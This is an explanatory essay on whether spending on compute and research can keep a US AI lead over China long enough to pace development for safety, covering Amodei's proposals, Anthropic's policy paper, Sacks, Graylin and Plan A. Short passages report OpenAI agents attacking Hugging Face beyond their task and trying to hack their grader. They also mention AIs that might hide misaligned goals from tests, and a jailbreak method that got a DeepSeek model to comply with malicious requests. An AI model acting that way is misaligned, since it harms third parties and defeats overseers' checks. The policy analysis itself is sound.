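# Can Investment in Compute and Research Sustain an AI Lead Large Enough to Help Safety?

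## What a lead in AI is and when it matters for safety

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in what its systems can do, usually stated in months. In 2026 the leading developers are American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the closest behind them are the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some AI companies and governments argue that being ahead is good for safety. They say a developer that is months ahead can test a model for longer, or hold it back, and still keep its lead, while one with a rival close behind feels it has to release. On this view, heavy spending on chips and research also supports caution, because it keeps the careful party ahead.

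Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for staying ahead in a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028. The company holds that democracies must lead in AI and that, since they start from great strength, their task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also called for slowing down and using the time to make AI systems safer. Many people want the lead without the slowdown, including President Trump, whose reason, quoted by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, is that "whoever wins AI wins".

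Whether a lead helps safety depends on whether a developer or country can keep it by spending, whether it is long enough for the safety work, and whether its holder will use it for that work. One of these conditions can hold without the others. A company might outspend everyone for a decade and never use a week of its lead for safety, because it could use that week to improve its product instead. Even a scrupulous company could give safety work very little extra time if it were only three weeks ahead.

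### Stating a lead in months

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Capability has no natural unit, so analysts must construct one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks (standard tests of coding, mathematics and other skills). Epoch estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% on each benchmark and how sharply scores rise with capability, then gives each model the ECI score that best predicts all its results. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, so eight points correspond to about seven months of progress.

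*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes two ways to convert scores into months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. The two gaps would be equal if the follower repeated the leader's progress at the same speed, but it may not.

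Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, shows how far the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ. On a preliminary score, it fell between two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months older, so the backward-looking gap was about five months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend until it met the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had launched in April. The trend reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a 90% band of roughly nine to 14 months. Most published figures are for the backward-looking gap, which can be measured without a forecast. A leader that wants to know how long it can pause before its rival catches up needs the forward-looking figure, counted from today rather than from the launch, since more than three of those 11 months had passed when Kimi K3 was announced.

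### Companies and countries

A company can be ahead by weeks while its country is ahead by months. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Companies within the United States overtake each other much faster. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later.

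So the seven-month lead belongs to the country as a whole, and no single company can use it on its own. If Google had stopped for seven months that spring, it would have lost ground to OpenAI long before any Chinese developer got close. The United States can use its lead for safety only if its leading companies slow down together, which requires a law or an agreement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that requires several to act together. He thinks domestic regulation is more likely to produce joint restraint among companies than any option now available is to produce it among countries, though he is fairly pessimistic about both.

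The same difference appears in chips. Using estimates made before 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. Progress depends on how much computing power one project can use, so a country with a smaller total could catch up, or even go ahead, by pooling its chips while its rival's stayed divided among competing firms.

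### Compute and what developers use it for

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Developers use research compute to run experiments that show which ideas work, training compute for the long run that produces a new model, and the rest to serve customers. Each answer a finished model gives takes some processing, which adds up across hundreds of millions of users. Research and training advance the most capable models, while serving customers doesn't do so directly but brings in revenue that may pay for the next round of chips.

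The distinction matters because a developer can cut the compute it uses to advance the frontier and still sell the AI it already has. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) suggests doing this by capping the compute that companies use for research and development while they continue to deploy AI. He also distinguishes the American lead in capability, which he puts at a few months, from the lead in compute, which he puts at about nine to one as of October 2026 and regards as a multiyear advantage.

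The compute ratio does not convert simply into a lead in months. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a ninefold advantage in compute gives a much smaller advantage in what models can do. For the same reason, a developer that slows down by giving up half its compute loses much less than half its progress. A lead also depends on algorithms, because effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A team that learns to train an equally good model with half the calculations doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

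### Followers, pacing and the safety tax

Fast-following means reaching a capability more cheaply because someone else reached it first. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A follower can also copy published methods, buy data after its price has fallen, or steal. The newsletter ChinaTalk uses the word "drafting" instead, from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind and keeps up with far less effort.

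Some followers then release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters that determine a model's behaviour so that anyone can run and modify it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is the gap that matters for some dangers, such as criminals using a model to break into computer networks. A leader's safeguards protect the public from that only until an open-weight model without those safeguards can do the same thing.

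Pacing means deliberately advancing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible. It need not mean a halt, and Amodei says he is not asking for one. Pacing also differs from delaying a release. A company that holds back a finished model for six months of testing may spend that time building the next one, using the unreleased model to help. Capability inside the company then grows as fast as before.

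The safety tax is the time, money, compute or performance that a developer gives up to build a system safely. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) include curating data, testing, research into social effects, and sometimes technical work to make a system reliable. They also include lost performance, as when a maker limits the speed of a self-driving car, and lost revenue from products that a company decides not to build. The tax need not be large. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete safety demands then under discussion would weaken the American position by perhaps 1 to 2%.

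A safety-relevant lead is one large enough that its holder can spend the extra time or compute that safety requires without being overtaken. Carlsmith calls using such a lead to slow down "burning a lead", and he describes slowing down without one as dropping out of the race. A developer that drops out may still do some good, for instance by publishing safety research, but the companies that stay in will keep taking the risks it wanted to avoid.

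### What a seven-month lead is worth

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and the follower makes one month's worth of progress every month (the arithmetic is the author's own). If the leader stops advancing, it has seven months for safety work before the follower catches up.

Now suppose the leader runs at half speed instead. The gap closes by half a month each month, so the follower catches up after 14 months. In that time the leader makes progress that would have taken seven months at full speed, so it has again gained seven months.

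The leader's speed doesn't change the total number of months gained. Suppose the lead is L months and the leader runs at a fraction r of the follower's pace. The follower catches up after L/(1 − r) months, during which the leader makes rL/(1 − r) months' worth of progress. The difference is always L. With a seven-month lead and the leader at nine-tenths speed, the follower takes 70 months to catch up, the leader makes 63 months' worth of progress, and the gain is still seven months.

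The speed does affect which models safety researchers can study. During a full stop, they spend seven months with one generation of models. At half speed, they have 14 months and see newer models as they arrive, which may teach them more but may also be more dangerous. Either way, the leader uses up its seven-month lead and ends up level with its rival. To finish two months ahead, it can use only five months of that lead. Carlsmith says developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation is safe, but a leader that uses up its lead on one stage has none left for the next unless it pulls ahead again.

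One of the example's two assumptions is that the follower's pace does not depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not fast-follow. If that is right, a leader that slows down leaves its follower less to copy, so the follower also slows down and the lead lasts longer than seven months. But a follower might also speed up by pooling its chips or, as Parrack warns, close most of the gap overnight by stealing the leader's models.

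The other assumption is that the lead has been measured correctly. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often wait months to release their strongest models, so ChinaTalk's analysis adds two months to the American lead. In the example, that would leave two more months for safety. Overestimating the lead would be worse than underestimating it, because the leader would be planning around time it does not have.

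### From race models to calls for pacing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, links a lead to caution. When all the teams know how capable the others are, the leader takes more precautions the larger its margin over the second-place team. The model assumes that the race ends when one team reaches the finish line. Askell and colleagues (2019) also expected a larger gap to weaken the leader's temptation to trade safety for speed, but they pointed out that AI development might have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay in front. In a race without an end, a company has to keep spending to maintain its lead.

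Another approach is for all developers to pause together, so that none of them needs a lead. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work, and that the other developers should be told and pause too. A public letter had called for a pause earlier that year. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

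By 30 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask their employers to slow down alone. The statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down by itself.

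Amodei published his September essay after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He wrote that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Even one year is longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI development.

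Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replied on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He welcomed the proposals but held that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so in his view the United States probably needs an international agreement. His estimate of many years is compatible with Astral Codex Ten's 1 to 2%, because that figure was for a set of concrete policy demands, while Lifland was estimating what it would take to be highly confident that AI systems far more capable than people will do what their developers intend. Nobody yet knows how to reach that level of confidence.

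## The case for keeping a compute lead and spending part of it on safety

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but the United States is only about seven months ahead of China, so he proposes lengthening the lead. In December 2026, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, drew attention to the passage central to his plan, where Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian states. If they slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese developers to pull ahead.

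Put together from Amodei's essays and Anthropic's policy paper, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI is becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to control it. An extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the danger.
2. Authoritarian governments must not build the most powerful AI first, because they would use it for repression and military advantage.
3. Chinese developers will not slow down merely because American ones do, so democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.
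4. The American lead rests on compute. China cannot make enough advanced chips, and its developers stay close by obtaining American chips and distilling American models.
5. Governments can restrict both the chips and the distillation, which would lengthen the lead.
6. Companies in democracies can slow down together, under rules that outsiders check, and use the time for safety.

The conclusion is that the United States and its allies should widen their lead over China and use some of it to slow down.

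### Amodei's three steps

Two developments changed Amodei's mind in the summer of 2026. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had drastically sped up progress. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

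Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Amodei considers this outside evaluation the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with evaluators by November.

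Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may violate antitrust law, so Amodei wants a waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. He thinks regulation would work best, because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes him urging companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

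The last step is for democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. If China and the United States slowed down equally, the American lead would survive. Amodei is cautious about how far such agreements can go because compliance is hard to verify. In November, he summarised his position as pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

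Developers would use the extra year or two to run their companies more carefully, test models for longer, and work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model). An agreement with China could provide some of that time. Without an agreement, the lead would have to be 12 to 24 months long to provide all of it.

### Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months

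Anthropic had given the same range four months earlier in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May. The paper said that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies acted quickly. It describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is only a few months behind.

Anthropic starts from the fact that the United States has far more compute than China, yet the best American models are only several months ahead. It attributes this small lead to Chinese developers smuggling American chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and distilling American models. In one smuggling case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Renting avoids the controls because American export law covers the sale of a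 chip but not its remote use.

Distillation also weakens chip controls. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) reports a letter of 27 July 2026 in which Amodei wrote that distillation takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. Chinese developers can therefore build much better models than their chips would normally allow.

Anthropic recommends bigger budgets for enforcing chip controls, action against smuggling, and limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. It also recommends tighter controls on chipmaking machines, to hold back China's own production. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the data-centre loophole by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper. To curb distillation, the company wants Congress to make clear that harvesting a model's outputs through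 fraudulent accounts is illegal, and it wants the government to punish companies that do it. It also wants American developers to share information about such attempts with each other and with the government. Chip controls would also help against distillation, which still takes some compute.

If all this works, Anthropic expects China to match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. It gives no calculation for this lead of 12 to 24 months, but argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and so get more out of its chips, and that this advantage compounds as AI does more of the research. That is a reason to expect the lead to grow, but it isn't enough to determine whether the lead would reach 12 months or only nine.

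ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without fast-following, which gives Anthropic's range some support. But that estimate is near the bottom of the range, and it assumes an end to all fast-following, including reading published research, which no export rule can prevent.

Anthropic also gives safety reasons for wanting a long lead. It expects that when China is close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models early and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also thinks American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, and reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of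 bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

In the May paper, Anthropic wanted the lead so that democracies could set the rules for AI, deter aggression and negotiate with Beijing from strength. The paper does not propose slowing down. In September, Amodei added the idea of using up the lead on safety work. The two uses compete, because every month of the lead that goes to safety work weakens the American negotiating position.

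### Why the AI Futures Project expects America to stay ahead

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, expected a shorter lead. In *Why America Wins*, it projected that China would be three to six months behind through 2028, even though it estimated that the United States had about five times as much compute. Unlike Anthropic, it attributed the short gap mainly to China pooling its chips. In its scenario, a single Chinese project holds 10% of the world's advanced compute and the leading American company holds 15 to 20%, so the American company has at most twice as much. If that explanation is right, the United States could lengthen its lead by pooling its own chips as well as by restricting China's.

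Some readers replied that China had a growing chip industry, plenty of electricity and a huge supply of researchers. The project answered that the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built. It thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly controlled the equipment. Electricity helps a country with AI only if it has chips to power, and the project expected the United States to find enough electricity through 2028.

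It gave three reasons why China's supply of researchers would not close the gap. First, ideas leak between companies, so neither country keeps a large advantage in algorithms for long. Second, if either country is ahead in algorithms, it is probably the United States. Third, researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the project's model of AI research, a workforce a thousand times larger makes progress only 25 times faster, so two to four times as many researchers would make little difference.

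The forecast depends heavily on when the crucial period comes. The project expected it in 2027 and 2028, but agreed that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s, when China might have its own chips as well as more electricity. This is a problem for pacing, since a slowdown of several years would itself push the crucial period into the 2030s. The project thought strict enforcement could preserve a strong American lead to 2035 and beyond, whereas under lax enforcement a slight lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030.

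### Safety rules beside a tenfold compute advantage

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2025 that safety rules cost too little to affect the race. The recent American bills he looked at, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would require companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

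Alexander guessed that the testing would cost a large company $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built. That is at most 0.1% of the training budget. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the cost of testing about tenfold, to 1% of the budget. He added another 1% for what campaigners would probably ask for next, such as independent audits and chips that report their location.

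If safety rules add 2% to training costs, a developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one only about 9.8 times as large. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each tenfold step is worth the same amount of time, the rules would shorten that lead by log(1.02)/log(10), or about 0.9%, which is three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China would shorten it far more, by eight to 17 months on the same scale, according to an estimate Alexander cites that the sales would cut the American advantage to about twofold.

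He adds that some safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead. Security requirements make models harder to steal, and location-reporting chips would be harder to smuggle. He makes an exception for laws that burden every business using AI, such as Colorado's AI Act, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster.

But Alexander's estimate of three to six days is for testing and disclosure rules, and pacing takes much more time. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). That is roughly ten times as long as Alexander's estimate, but still a small part of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

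### Whether the present lead is enough

Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" while democracies pace AI development, but he is asking for legislation now, without waiting for the lead to grow. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should first widen its lead, by tightening export controls and acting against distillation, so that it would be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

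Others think the United States can start from the lead it has. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American developers' compute would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese developers would have less to copy. That strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for an agreement with China. Parrack also bases his proposal on the existing compute advantage. The AI Futures Project wants stricter chip controls but would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI responsibly.

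Much of this disagreement comes from how much extra time each author wants. A seven-month lead is easily long enough for Alexander's few days or Anthropic's six weeks. It is too short for a year or two unless China also slows down, and far too short for the many years that Lifland thinks would make the risk very small.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to its models, so it gains when Chinese competitors fall behind. Export controls leave them short of chips, and limits on distillation make it harder to copy Claude's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In the company's favourable scenario for 2028, Chinese AI firms do not compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, stated this aim openly in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, saying that American hardware should not power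 Chinese data centres, whether to reach the frontier or "to compete with U.S. companies".

Critics make a similar charge about pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators becomes a competitive advantage once governments require the same of its rivals.

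Anthropic's closest answer is about its motives in general. Amodei wrote in November that the company had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but adds that at other times it does not. Open-weight models often undercut Anthropic on price, but Amodei wrote in his July letter that the company has never called for a ban on them.

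Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to check the 12-to-24-month figure against estimates from people who do not stand to profit from it. That interest does not show that the controls would fail, and Alexander and the AI Futures Project, who have no models to sell, also want stricter controls on chips.

### What the evidence must establish

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The case for widening the lead and spending part of it depends on the answers, and on several other claims that evidence can support or undermine:

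- The United States is ahead by at least several months in the capabilities that matter, counting models that companies have not released.
- Heavy spending keeps a developer in front, even though its rivals are spending heavily too.
- More compute produces a longer lead. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's compute but is only about six months ahead.
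- The compute advantage will last through the period when safety work matters most.
- Restrictions on chips and distillation would add months to the lead, and China could not cancel the gain by making its own chips or finding other ways to copy.
- AI that does AI research will not let a follower catch up suddenly, or make the leader unwilling to slow down.
- When the leader slows down, the follower does not speed up enough to use up the lead early.
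- Companies and governments that have a lead will give some of it up for safety.
- The months they gain are enough to make AI substantially safer.

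## The cases against relying on a lead

Some of Amodei's critics want the United States to develop AI faster, and others want it to go much more slowly. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the American lead is too short to give any of it up. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that no AI lead will last, however hard Washington tries to protect it. Others think that making AI safe will take many years, and that only an agreement with China could provide that much time.

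### Sacks: "every month counts"

In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sacks estimated that the United States had "somewhere between a three and six month lead". He reasoned in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was about four months older. By 8 June 2026, he had left his White House post and raised his estimate. He said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts".

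He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would vet AI models as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. He thought it could make the United States lose the race. He also saw very little evidence of the imminent catastrophe that supporters of regulation feared, though he said he was open to it.

A short lead leaves little room for error. Suppose the United States stops advancing for six months because it believes it is nine months ahead, but its lead is actually three. If China keeps up its pace, China will be three months ahead when the pause ends.

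Sacks also wanted to use the lead for defence. In May 2026, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he predicted that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He wanted Americans to use that time to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If American companies slow down while Chinese ones do not, defenders have less time with the better models before attackers get something similar.

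The administration used the same reasoning when it refused to slow down in September 2026. The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted "to keep it that way". He also said winning would help address the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to take the lead on safety and warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

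Sacks was more accommodating. He told Altman and Amodei to go ahead if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He noted that caution was in their own interest, since a company could face enormous legal claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he also suspected Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors.

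This support for a voluntary slowdown is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts, because a month's delay sets the country back equally whether a company chooses it or a regulator requires it. Companies also have a reason to ask for permission to slow down together, since doing so might break antitrust law.

Alexander estimates that testing and disclosure rules would shorten the US lead by only days, a small loss even if every month counts. An approval agency would cause a longer delay, but if it only delayed the release of finished models, companies would lose revenue, and perhaps customers, without necessarily losing their lead in capability. Marcus writes in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap, but not because the United States regulates AI too much.

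The most serious objection to Sacks is that being ahead of China does not protect a country from its own AI systems. An American company built the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a month after Sacks said there was little evidence of danger. By September he was telling the companies that he did not see what they saw in their labs. Altman, whose company built those agents, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

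### Graylin: no lead lasts

Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, spent 35 years working on technology in the United States and China. In spring 2026, he questioned the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage. AGI usually means AI that matches people at almost any mental task.

He argues that AI development has no finish line because capability keeps improving in many directions and competitors can reproduce each advance. He says the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few per cent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. Once good models are cheap and plentiful, he thinks, the advantage passes from whoever builds the best model to whoever uses AI most widely. He considers China well placed to compete on use because it accounts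 for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and developers in many countries build on its models.

He also doubts that a country could do much with a short lead. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model for secret work, and he cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old Claude model. To turn a brief lead into dominance, a country would have to launch an all-out attack with an untested system, and he expects the retaliation would be devastating.

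His main evidence against chip controls is that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the US government was tightening them. Stanford's AI Index also found the gap closing on several tests in 2024, but his figure of two or three months is well below most other recent estimates. Sacks estimated six to nine months in June 2026, and ChinaTalk later estimated six to seven.

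Even if the gap did shrink that much, the controls may have kept it from shrinking further. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* that without the controls, the largest AI supercomputers would very likely already be in China, running on American technology. Anthropic would add that China closed part of the gap by evading the controls and distilling American models. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, since about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. He also thinks the controls do lasting damage to American leverage because they push China to develop its own chips.

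### What the nuclear monopoly shows

Graylin points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, based closely on an American design that its spies had obtained.

The comparison holds for how knowledge spreads. A follower that knows something can be done, and has seen how someone else did it, avoids most dead ends. AI know-how may spread even faster, because a spy can copy a model's parameters or a training method but not a stock of plutonium. Graylin says that securing software is almost impossible by comparison.

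The comparison with the US atomic monopoly also fails because the bomb was a fixed target, and the Soviet Union ended the monopoly as soon as it built one. The AI frontier keeps moving, so a developer that matches last year's best model is still behind. This follows from Graylin's own claim that AI has no finish line. The physical bottlenecks also differ, since the Soviet Union could produce its own plutonium by 1949, whereas China still cannot make the most advanced chips in large numbers.

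Four years would also be a very long lead in AI. The United States could take the extra year or two that Amodei wants and still be at least two years ahead.

Graylin gives good reasons to doubt that any country can dominate AI permanently. The best reply to his argument as a whole is that even a temporary lead can help safety, provided it lasts as long as the safety work. He accepts that export controls might gain time in a conflict. His argument weakens Trump's position more than Amodei's, because if nobody ever wins AI permanently, giving up a few months does not mean losing.

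But trying to stay ahead can also create dangers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by a co-author of Graylin's, warns that if the United States or China thought the other was close to AGI, it might attack the other's data centres. It also warns that China might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. The essay argues that American chip controls block cooperation on safety, since no safeguards can work worldwide if China has no part in writing them. If that is right, the measures that lengthen the lead also make an agreement harder to reach.

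### Plan A: a slowdown until 2040

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. The project presented the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project also sketched alternatives, which according to the consultancy Timewell include racing at full speed, sabotaging China and halting indefinitely. Its Plan C, which uses up some of the lead to work on safety, is close to what Amodei proposes.

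Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough to make superintelligence safe. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says developers would probably have to stop several times along the way, and perhaps repeat some training with a different design. They could not rely on tests to know when to stop, because a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late to correct them.

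The two governments do not trust each other, so Plan A begins by controlling AI chips. The governments would order the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. Each country would then move its chips to data centres that have monitoring equipment and that the other country could inspect. Engineers would need another year or two to develop the equipment, which might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

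Companies would keep building better models, up to a capability limit that both countries raised together. They would publish their training methods but not the trained parameters. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries. The pause could continue if they had not solved alignment.

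The authors also planned for the possibility that the deal collapses. By then each side would have far more compute than when it signed, so a new race would go even faster than the old one. They therefore want each country to be able to destroy the compute the other has added since the deal. For example, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that either country could destroy the other's new data centres without attacking the other's territory.

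Under Plan A, the United States would deliberately give up its lead. The plan calls for several companies in several countries to reach similar levels, out of fear of what a single company or government could do with a large advantage. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says this is one reason China might sign, since it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement.

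Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if governments carried it out, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. He told Axios in *First look* that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who will probably not listen.

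### A stricter agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping much earlier. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and presented the proposal at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the paper calls for an agreement that the United States and China would enforce worldwide.

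The limits depend on the total number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

A proposed agreement would ban training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could keep making AI more capable without exceeding the limits on training. People could still use existing AI.

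Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, the world would go without some useful AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might also expose secrets. The agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though they think the present course creates more. They accept these drawbacks because they believe that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign.

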